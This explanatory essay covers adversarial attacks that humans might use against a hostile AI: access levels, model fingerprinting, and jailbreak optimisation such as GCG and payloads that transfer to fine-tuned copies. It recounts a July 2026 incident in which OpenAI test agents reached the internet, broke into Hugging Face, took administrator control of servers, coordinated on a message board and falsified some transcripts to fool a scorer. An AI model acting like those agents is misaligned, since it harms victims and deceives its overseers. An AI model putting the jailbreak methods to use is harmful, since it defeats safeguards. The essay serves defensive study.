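# Attacking a hostile AI system: what access humans would have, and whether black-box and transfer attacks would work

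## Why attack a hostile AI, and what access means

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by giving it an input designed to do so. Researchers described such attacks on image-recognition networks in 2013 and have since found attacks that work on language models, robot controllers and game-playing programs. Some writers on AI safety infer that people might be able to use them against a hostile AI, meaning one that acts against the people trying to stop it. It might have escaped, been copied by thieves, or been directed to act this way. The human attackers are the people trying to make it fail, together with the AI tools they use.

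Neural networks fail on adversarial inputs, and attackers are still mostly ahead after a decade of work on defences. A hostile AI that outperforms people at planning and programming may therefore still fail badly on some inputs, and people who found such an input could stop a system they could not otherwise match. Whether they could find one, and whether the AI would ever read it, depends on how much access they have to the system.

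### Adversarial inputs

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows the standard example, a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, the same classifier labels the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

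The attacker finds this change with the same method used to train the network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. If f is the network, x the picture, y the correct label and L the loss, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays under some limit. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the attacker can work out how to alter every pixel at once. As Carlini points out, nobody can run gradient descent on ordinary compiled software to find its bugs, so people have to look for them one at a time.

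Adversarial inputs can be noticeable, and they don't have to be images. They include the prompts that "jailbreak" a chatbot, which Scientific American describes as making it give out harmful information that it was trained to suppress. The payload is the text, image or sequence of moves meant to cause the failure.

The evidence that defences lose is strong for images. Carlini counts over nine thousand papers in ten years, with very limited progress. He gives the example of a defence from a leading security conference. Its own evaluation showed the classifier becoming more accurate under attack, which suggested to him that the attack was moving in the wrong direction. He reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. The best defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, improved steadily up to 2020 and then levelled off. Highly capable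 systems can be vulnerable too, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports exploits against a program that surpasses top professionals. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to a particular defence get past protections against jailbreaks and against instructions planted in text.

There are reasons to discount this record a little. The image researchers assumed an attacker who holds the entire model and may alter any pixel, and Carlini allows that this problem may have been too hard. Text also gives an attacker less room to make changes. A picture has about a million continuously adjustable values, while each position in a text holds one of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, the word-pieces that a language model reads. Carlini thinks this could make text easier to defend, but he also thinks nobody knows how to check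 a language-model defence reliably. A report quoted on a University of Edinburgh page found that better understanding of model internals had advanced both attacks and defences, "without a clear winner".

### Would a far more capable AI still be vulnerable?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR.AI, an AI-safety research nonprofit, gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy), a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. They call these estimates subjective.

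Their case for "never" begins with the point that progress in machine learning tends to help both attackers and defenders. The systems of 2040 would probably resist the attacks of 2020, but they might well be vulnerable to attacks invented in between. Human-level intelligence would not make a system immune, because people manipulate other people, sometimes to the point where cult members give up their possessions or their lives. There is also evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so the most capable system at a given time might be among the more exploitable ones.

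The same essay gives reasons to doubt this. Cryptography looked like a permanent stalemate for decades. Both sides broke each other's ciphers in the Second World War, and the Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood every practical attack so far. Robustness could improve in a similar way once large parts of the economy depend on AI and AI systems do some of the research. Most known adversarial failures also look like incompetence, where the system misunderstands something about the world, so a system that understood more might make fewer of them.

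For human attackers, a more relevant number than the 35% is the 80% chance, based on FAR.AI's figures, that robustness will still be unsolved for some period after transformative AI appears. A hostile AI could emerge during that period. FAR.AI's definition of "solved" is also lenient. The problem would count as solved even if an attacker could temporarily divert most of an AI's resources, provided that the harm was not permanent and that such exploits eventually ran out. A temporary diversion might be enough for people trying to reach a power switch.

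FAR.AI does not conclude that people would have the upper hand, however. Its main worry is that a powerful AI model could exploit the helper models that many safety plans use to train or check it. The essay also considers what could happen if no AI system becomes robust, including constant mutual exploitation, deterrence like that between nuclear powers, and agreements among AI systems not to attack one another. Human attackers would be using AI tools that also have weaknesses. The advantage goes to whichever side can reach the other's weak points first, and a capable AI might also repair itself.

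### Achilles heels

An attack might also exploit the way an AI makes decisions. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper (2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system could hold a stable delusion that leads it to make obviously bad choices in rare situations. He calls such a delusion an Achilles heel and gives it four properties: a designer or training process can introduce it (implantability), it persists over time (stability), it causes failures in niche situations (impairment), and it does little or no harm to ordinary performance (subtlety). He reasons that an agent's success in the situations it normally meets is little evidence that it will succeed in situations built to defeat it, because a decision rule can work almost everywhere and still fail in a few cases.

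One of his examples, from work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, shows how this could happen. A reliable predictor offers the agent two boxes. The predictor has put a loss of 1 dollar in the box it expects the agent to choose and 3 dollars in the other. Suppose the agent follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes and so treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. If it gives probability p to the loss being in box A, it expects to gain 3 − 4p dollars from choosing A and 4p − 1 from choosing B. These values add up to 2, so at least one box looks worth a dollar or more, and the agent plays. It loses a dollar because the predictor has foreseen its choice, and the same reasoning then leads it to play again.

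Casper is cautious about using this to control an AI. The game works only if the agent follows the rules, and a sufficiently powerful agent could just take the money. A bribe could often get the same behaviour more easily. An agent that learns about its weakness, perhaps by reading the literature on it, may be able to correct for it. The people running the game would also need to predict the agent reliably. They could do that in principle if they had its source code, but that is a demanding form of access. He sees more promise in an agent believing that it may be in a simulation whose operators will shut it down for misbehaving, though that belief could fade if no one ever intervened.

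Readers of Casper's informal summary, *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, discussed using the idea as a weapon. One suggested keeping a stock of unpublished "philosophical landmines", problems that are simple to state but would take an AI unlimited computation to resolve, and put their chance of working at about 0.1 per cent. Another replied that an AI these puzzles could stop would probably run into them without human help, so the dangerous AI is one they barely slow down. This is a good objection to traps that rely on general puzzles, but it is weaker against an input that fits one particular network, because the network is unlikely to come across that input by accident.

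Developers could also plant a weakness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, imagines training a model to shut itself off on receiving a secret phrase, and hiding this behaviour in the weights so well that the model could not find it by inspecting itself. Earlier work argues that this is provably possible for some classes of model, but Aaronson notes that other researchers have found technical problems in it. Hiding the phrase would not be enough, because the AI could wrap itself in code that intercepts any output resembling a shutdown command, or train a second AI without the hidden behaviour. Casper similarly argues that most Achilles heels would not survive by default in a successor that the system builds.

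### What attackers might want the payload to do

"Making the AI fail" can refer to several aims, and a payload that achieves one may be useless for another. *Hacking AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, groups attacks on machine learning by whether they cause a system to stop working, make mistakes or leak information. These correspond to the first three aims below.

Halting means making the system stop working, for instance by getting an agent to shut itself down or enter an endless loop. Causing misperception means making it mistake one thing for another, as the classifier did with the cat. A hostile AI might treat a decoy server as a real one, or a real instruction as noise. Making it reveal something could give the attackers the location of its copies, its plans or its passwords. Attackers could also degrade its work, so that it keeps running but is slower, makes more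 errors or spends computing time on useless tasks.

How reliable an attack must be depends on its aim. A payload that works once in fifty attempts is a poor way to halt a system with many copies, but one success may be enough to learn where the copies are.

### The ladder of access

Researchers classify adversarial attacks by what the attacker can see. In the common shorthand, which FAR.AI uses, an attack is white box if the attacker has the weights and source code, gray box if the attacker can send queries, and black box if the attacker has only general knowledge. Many papers also call query attacks "black box", so it is clearer to name what the attacker has. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates attacks that use the weights, a substitute model, output scores or output decisions. Guessing without any of these can be added as a fifth category, with the least access.

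White-box access means having the target's weights. The attackers can compute gradients on the target itself, run as many trials as their computers allow, and measure how a payload performs on that model before using it. They can also study a defence and design around it if they know what it is.

Query access is the next level down. It lets attackers send the target chosen inputs and see some part of the response. In its more informative form, the response includes scores, such as the probability that a classifier gives to each label. Scores let attackers see whether a small change to the input helped, even when the answer stayed the same, so they can search for a failure without the gradient. *Back in Black* (2021) describes these attacks as repeated queries that gradually shape the harmful input. They can require many queries, and the target's operator may limit the number.

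With decisions only, the attackers see a label, a reply or an action, but not how close the system came to a different one. They can still search by trying variations until the behaviour changes, but they learn less from each query than they would with scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that this setting matters more in practice than one with scores, because deployed systems rarely expose them. A hostile AI would be an extreme case, since its opponents might see only what it does.

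Attackers who cannot query the target may have a related model. They can design the payload on this proxy and then use it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. It works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, which the attackers cannot confirm until they try. Defenders can prepare for this by training on adversarial examples taken from several substitute models. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that this defense stopped nearly every attack in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

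At the lowest level of access, the attackers can only guess what the system is, for example, a large language model that reads web pages. They can try payloads that have worked on many systems of that type. This might work, since human researchers have broken systems on the first attempt with no inside knowledge, but the attackers would have little basis for predicting whether it would.

A position on the ladder describes how well attackers can design a payload, but they still have to get the target to read it. Delivery is whether the target reads the payload, and compliance is whether it then does what the payload is meant to make it do. Attackers may have a perfect copy of the weights but no channel to the running system, or they may be able to send it text every day without knowing anything about its internals.

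### Three cases

Access depends heavily on where the hostile AI is running and where it came from.

In case A, the AI is an agent that runs on its developer's own servers but acts outside its permissions. In case B, it is an exfiltrated model, meaning that its weights are on computers the developer does not control. Case A can turn into case B. For example, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that its developer uses for automated research. The model concludes that compliance is against its interest and secretly deploys copies of itself over the internet.

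Case C covers successors that the hostile AI has retrained and systems of unknown origin. A retrained successor may resemble a model that people hold, but its weights differ, and retraining may have removed a weakness that the original developers planted. Attackers facing a system of unknown origin would first have to identify it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants, playing senior US national-security officials, responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. Attribution would also matter to human attackers because, until they know which family of models the system belongs to, they cannot tell whether any model they hold would serve as a proxy.

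## What access humans would have

A model that escapes from its developer's servers, or a thief who steals it, normally copies the weight files and leaves the originals in place. The developer then has white-box access to a duplicate of the hostile AI, which stays exact at least until the AI changes itself.

The people under attack often have much less access. If the AI has broken into the computers of a company or government department, the victim has a record of what happened on them and perhaps nothing else. It gets the model's weights only if the developer recognises the model as its own and agrees to help. A government could try to compel the developer to help, but it would first have to know which developer made the model.

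### What the developer still holds

A retained copy is useful only if the developer knows which version to look at. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, and a laboratory may run several at once. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the shutdown of a family of internal research models after agents built on OpenAI's models attacked another company that July. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work with the family had stopped. They later identified one more checkpoint, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

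OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company as having "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone who wanted to design an attack on that copy would have to persuade OpenAI to restore access.

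The hostile AI might also reach the copy. In July the agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research environment. An AI with similar rights over the storage that holds the weights could delete or alter them, so a developer needs an offline copy to be sure of keeping one.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model, so humans who have the same weights may not have the same system. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying AI attackers, the harness supplies the tools, processes their output before the model reads it, and controls how commands run. In case A, the developer normally has the harness too. After a theft, the thieves or the AI itself may have written a new harness, and a filter in it could remove a payload that works on the bare model.

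The developer also knows more than anyone else about the training data, though it may not know everything. OpenAI found in its investigation that it had trained the model behind many of the July agents during a period when agents had unintended internet access and were leaving messages for one another on an internal server. An outsider would have had no way to learn this. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the messages were.

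Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are an exception to this asymmetry. If a hostile AI is built on one, its victims can get the same base model once they know which model it is. They would still lack any changes the AI's operators made through further training.

### The three cases compared

The developer is in the strongest position in case A, where the AI runs on the developer's servers. It has the weights and the records of what the agent read and wrote. It can also put text directly into the agent's context, the material the model reads before producing its next output. But a developer that knows which process to stop can usually stop it, so an adversarial attack matters mainly when the AI has interfered with the controls. If the developer sells the model, outsiders can query a version of it, though that version may have different instructions and safeguards.

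In case B, the developer has a duplicate but no direct access to the running system. Whoever operates the stolen copy decides what goes into it, so other people can only send it text through something it reads, such as a web page, an email account or a server it contacts. They see its messages and its actions on their own machines. Their access could improve suddenly if police seized one of its computers, which might hold the weights, the harness and the logs.

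In case C, the original developer has an earlier version of the retrained target, and the two may resemble each other less after each round of retraining. If the system's origin is unknown, people have its behaviour and whatever they can infer from it. If they identify the model, they move into the better position of one of the other cases.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Who can send inputs | What outputs people can see | Who knows the training data | How long access lasts |
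|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent on its developer's servers | The developer | The developer directly; others through material the agent reads | The developer sees transcripts, sometimes with written reasoning; victims see actions on their machines | The developer | Weights: as long as the developer keeps them. Live agent: until it stops or leaves |
| B: exfiltrated model | Whoever runs it; the developer has an identical copy | Whoever runs it; others through material it reads | Its messages and its actions on other people's machines | The developer, up to the theft | The copy stays exact until someone retrains the stolen model; a channel lasts until the AI stops reading it |
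| C: retrained successor | Whoever runs it; the developer has an ancestor | As in B | As in B | The developer knows the original data but not the additions | The ancestor remains available but may become a poorer match |
| C: unknown origin | Whoever runs it; possibly an unidentified developer | As in B | As in B | Nobody among the human attackers | No weights until someone identifies the model |

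### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The same AI can fall under different cases for different people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The agents were case A for OpenAI but case C for Hugging Face, because Hugging Face did not know what model was attacking it.

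Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system running on a swarm of short-lived machines. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They thought the harness looked like one built for security research, but they did not know which model it used, or whether that was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by then, but it could not have told the police which developer to contact.

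The choice of analysis tools also limited what the victim, Hugging Face, could learn. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker, and blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

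Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The summary covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Besides their own records, the investigators had some of the agents' logs. They had recovered these while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base. The agents had encrypted much of their attack code, and the investigators deciphered most of it with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2.

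Outsiders could also see some of the traces. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. According to *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, a public repository also automatically captured some of the attack code. These traces show what the agents did, but they don't let anyone question the agents.

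Even a detailed record of actions can leave the purpose unclear. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Investigators at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could read the agents' written reasoning. They thought the main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The difference would matter to someone planting a decoy, which has to resemble something the agents are looking for.

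OpenAI had far more information but did not connect it to the attack until well into July. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning of its research network. Responders linked this to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a software-package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made changes, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

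After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI, whose models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI thus linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face by matching credentials and names, about a week after that attack ended. It told the public on 21 July.

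OpenAI had kept records that no victim could have collected. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked at OpenAI for six days, starting on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They needed OpenAI's permission, although it gave them more data over three visits.

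Agents had falsified parts of these records in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, making them show a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small-scale spoofing, which it attributes to the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts. The investigators also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Even with a developer's level of access, human attackers could be misled if they relied on such transcripts to judge whether a payload had worked.

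Outsiders could query one of the two models behind the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells it to the public. But the agents ran it without the classifiers that screen the commercial version and with fewer other safeguards, so tests on the commercial version could have given misleading results. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the other model, an internal prototype that only a small number of its employees used.

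### Whether anyone could have sent the agents an input

Several people and companies controlled something that the agents read. OpenAI had the most direct access, because it ran the models and owned the server that hosted the message board. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also acted on what they read there. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent.

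OpenAI could have posted a message on this board, and many agents would probably have read it. It is less certain that they would have obeyed an order to stop, because the instructions they followed came from other agents working on the same problem, and such an order would have conflicted with that work.

Hugging Face also had an unintended channel to the agents. When they ran commands inside its systems, the results went back to them through Hugging Face's own programming interface and through datasets on its site. In principle, the company could have inserted text of its choice into those results, if it had discovered the channel during the attack and left it open long enough to use it. Hugging Face instead closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Most victims would probably do the same, because leaving access open gives the attacker more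 time to do damage.

Other people had weaker opportunities to influence the agents. The agents' outside base was a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service. If the owners had noticed the intrusion, they could have changed what the agents found there. The agents also read public websites, including a bug-tracking page on 8 July. Someone able to add text to such a page could have reached the agents without knowing anything about their model, but would have had little reason to expect them to visit it.

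Timing also made an attack harder. The intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, three days before the public heard of it, so a payload prepared in response to the announcement would have arrived too late. Agents were still active on OpenAI's servers on 19 July, but OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after that day's first alert. OpenAI had the best access to the agents, but once it understood what was happening, it also had the least need for an adversarial attack, because it could stop the runs itself. If the agents had been running on stolen weights elsewhere, OpenAI would still have had its own copy of the weights to study, but reaching the running copies would have been much harder.

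### Identifying a model from its behaviour

If the agents had not left credentials behind, Hugging Face would have needed another way to find out which model it was facing. Model fingerprinting identifies a language model from patterns in its outputs or internal workings. Some developers plant a fingerprint in advance, for instance by training the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. People facing an unknown AI usually have to rely on patterns the model already has.

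These habits appear in very simple tasks. A language model told to pick numbers at random tends to pick some more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to produce 294 integers between 1 and 355. They trained a classifier on how often each number appeared and how it related to the numbers before it. The classifier identified the correct model 92.7% of the time from one answer and 97.1% from four.

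That result applies to a closed set, meaning that the correct model was always one of the 51 the classifier already knew. Placing a model in the right family can be harder. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared very short answers collected through repeated requests to 165 models. This placed models in the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The method was better at checking whether a service was running the model it claimed to run, with an error rate of 7.3% when the test was set so that false matches and missed matches were equally common.

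The operator's instructions can also disguise a model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested whether fingerprinting methods could identify 12 models under 18 sets of instructions, choosing from 27 candidates. Three earlier methods identified the correct model between 7.5% and 48.1% of the time when their reference fingerprints came from a general set of instructions. The paper's new method identified it 80.6% of the time and included it in its top five guesses 92.1% of the time.

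AdaptPrint first asks the target a question that suits its apparent job. It then gives each candidate model the first part of the target's answer to continue. The candidate whose continuation most resembles the rest of the answer gets a higher score. Because the candidates continue a long piece of the target's own text, the target's hidden instructions have less influence on the comparison.

#### How far changes to the model spoil the match

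The tests described so far mainly used standard models, but a stolen model may have been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples). In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace altered models back to their source. They sent both models a set of questions, then the same questions with small changes, such as swapped letters. A text encoder turned each answer into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), so they could measure how each change to a question shifted the answer.

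Let sᵢ be the shift in the source model's answer after change i, and tᵢ the shift in the suspect's answer after the same change. Both are scaled to a standard length. With K changes, the score is:

τ = (1/K) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · (tᵢ − t̄)

Here s̄ and t̄ are the average shifts for each model. Subtracting them removes whatever all of a model's shifts have in common. The score is high when the same change to a question moves both models' answers in similar directions, which is more likely if one model derives from the other. The test used four questions and four altered versions of each. With ten answers to each of these 20 prompts, it needed 200 answers from each model.

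Han and colleagues applied this to 13 source models and 149 other model instances. Some of the 149 were unrelated to the source models, and others were source models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or run with different settings for choosing words. Given one related pair and one unrelated pair, the score ranked the related pair higher about 78% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 40% of the related ones. A white-box method that compares the models' internal activity found 63% at the same false-positive rate.

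Those figures combine fine-tuning with the other changes, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from fine-tuning alone. But a match can be unreliable even when the false alarm rate is low. If investigators compared a hostile AI with 50 possible sources, one of which was correct, they should expect 0.4 correct matches and about 0.5 false ones at those rates. Any single match would then be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced an earlier method, also says it is difficult to trace a model's origin from its answers alone, because the answers vary between attempts.

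#### When the target will not answer questions

An AI that is breaking into a company's computers has no reason to answer test questions, so *Say Shibboleth* proposes identifying it with honeypots, which are fake services set up to attract attackers. To reach something it wants, such as the keys for deploying software, the agent has to write certain text, name its model and wait while the service holds a connection open. The defenders compare its writing with traces from known models, and the way it handles the connection can give clues about the harness.

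*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent from the agent's mistakes. The method inserts ambiguous material that tends to cause errors when the model formats a request to a tool. The first error helps to identify the model's family, and the sequence of attempted repairs helps to distinguish models within that family. The method was 96.0% accurate even when the agent was disguising its identity. Both methods require the defender to control something the agent reads, so they depend on delivery just as a payload does.

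Captured text might provide a clue to which model wrote it, without any interaction with the model. In a small preliminary test, Li and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of four models and calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer. The models generally assigned the highest probability to their own answers. Hugging Face could in principle have run the same test on the agents' recovered text using open-weight models, and asked several developers of closed models to run it on theirs. However, the test used ordinary answers from fairly small models, and commands or attack code might carry much less of a model's style.

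A system of unknown origin may also be missing from the list of known models, and a classifier that must choose from that list will name one anyway. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting the best match only when its score is far enough ahead of the second. A heavily retrained successor might produce no match, and human attackers would then have to guess at a proxy or work only from the AI's observed behavior.

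## Using a retained copy of the weights

A developer that recognises an escaped AI as its own model can use the copy it kept to search for payloads and test them without alerting the target. If the escaped model still has the same weights and receives the payload in the same context, it should respond much as the copy did. But the AI, or the people running it, may have changed the weights or the context, so the developer needs to know how much change would stop a payload from working.

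### Projected gradient descent

As with the photograph of the cat, the attacker looks for a permitted change to an input x that makes the loss L as large as possible. For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) permits changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as mistaking a decoy for a real server, can instead make the loss for that answer as small as possible.

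Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to solve the problem for images:

1. Start from a random point among the permitted images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

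Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient at xₜ and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, it can change by at most 8, and α is 2. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 108 after four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses. Human attackers could therefore expect to find many payloads of about the same strength, and could replace one that stopped working. A much longer search would probably not find a much stronger payload.

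The same experiments show how much having the weights helps an attacker. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attack. It labelled 64% of images correctly under transfer attacks, but only 46% when the attacker had its weights. Having the weights therefore raised the attacker's success rate from 36% to 54% of images.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Because text consists of separate tokens, an attacker can't adjust it in small steps along the gradient. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps and then tests them.

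The attackers choose a target text for the model to write. The loss is L(x) = −log p(target | x), where p is the probability that the model continues the input x with exactly that text. The loss falls towards zero as the target becomes certain. In jailbreak experiments, the target is usually an opening phrase that agrees to a forbidden request, because a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. Human attackers could instead choose, for example, the command that ends an agent's run.

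The search then works as follows:

1. Add a string of filler tokens to the input. The attackers may change only these.
2. For each position in the string, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
3. Keep the k most promising tokens for each position.
4. Pick B of these single swaps at random, run the model on each and record the true loss.
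5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each round has about two million possible swaps. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) set k to 256 and B to 512, so the gradient narrowed the choice to 5,120 swaps and they ran the model on 512 of them. They tested 256,000 candidates over 500 rounds, which took about ten minutes per payload on a model with 7 billion parameters.

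Zou and colleagues used GCG to make Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, write an exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tests swaps at only one position per round, succeeded 25% of the time. An attacker can also use GCG to search for a single string that works in many contexts, by adding up the losses for several prompts and bringing in another prompt each time the string succeeds on the current ones. People attacking a hostile AI would probably need this version, since they would seldom know what else was in its context.

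### Designing for a target that has changed

A developer can alter its own copy in the ways that thieves or the AI might have altered theirs, then design the payload to work on every version. Two groups of researchers have tested forms of this, though neither was trying to stop a hostile AI.

In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for owners to prove that a suspicious model is a copy of theirs. They used GCG to find text that makes Meta's Llama 2 7B give a preset answer. To help the text keep working when the model or chat template changes, they minimised the average loss over several versions of the model and several templates, which are the formats that separate instructions, questions and replies. Their best combination used the original model, a smaller version with parts removed, and two templates.

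Tan and colleagues used GCG to make jailbreak payloads on an original model, fine-tuned several copies of that model, and recorded which payloads also worked on the copies. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which payloads would transfer, using the original model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes between input and output. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier's accuracy was at least about 75% when it used the deeper layers. Finally, they rewrote payloads to move the hidden states in the direction the classifier associates with success on the copies.

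This method, called Probe-Guided Projection, needed few practice copies. Against one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, payloads worked 59% of the time with one practice copy, 65% with two and 67% with three.

The two groups defined success differently. Tan and colleagues counted any harmful answer to a forbidden request, so many answers would qualify, whereas Wang and colleagues needed one particular answer. The test Wang and colleagues used is closer to the problem of making an AI issue a shutdown command. The jailbreak results may be better evidence of how easily people could disrupt an AI in less specific ways.

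### New instructions and compressed weights

An exfiltrated model may have a new system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the rest of its input. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that earlier fingerprinting methods began to fail after even short additions to this prompt, such as an instruction to reason before answering or the name of the company running the model. When Wang and colleagues designed their text for several chat templates, it produced the preset answer from the unaltered model 90% of the time, up from 78%.

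Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks mostly still worked when the researchers added either a reminder to behave safely or examples of refusals to the target's input. The success rate fell by less than 9 percentage points for models derived from seven of the eight original models, and by about 20 points for those derived from the eighth. A new harness could make a larger difference, because it also changes the descriptions of tools, the format of their results and what the agent remembers. A developer that had captured some of the target's traffic could try to rebuild the harness and include it in the tests.

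The harness might also filter out strange text. GCG payloads look like random tokens, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a filter for improbable text catches them with little effect on ordinary use. Tan and colleagues' payloads read more naturally, and such a filter did not lower their success rate.

Thieves with limited hardware might quantise the model, storing its weights with less precision. This seems to do little to protect it from attacks. When Tan and colleagues stored the weights of fine-tuned models in 8-bit and 4-bit form instead of 16-bit, attack success rates rose or fell by no more than 6 points.

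Pruning, which removes some of the weights, had a larger effect on Wang and colleagues' preset answers. Removing 5% of the weights at random cut success from 78% to 44%, and removing 5% with a different method cut it to 14%. Their best combination raised the 14% back to 72%.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the retained copy no longer matches the model exactly. Tan and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning eight open-weight chat models on five datasets of general instructions, programming and mathematics. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which a payload designed on the original model worked. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over the five datasets.

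| Original model | GCG, original | GCG, fine-tuned | Probe-Guided Projection, original | Probe-Guided Projection, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24 | 87 | 70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9 | 82 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12 | 96 | 76 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17 | 100 | 89 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 18 | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 100 | 86 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24 | 100 | 67 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72 | 40 | 99 | 86 |

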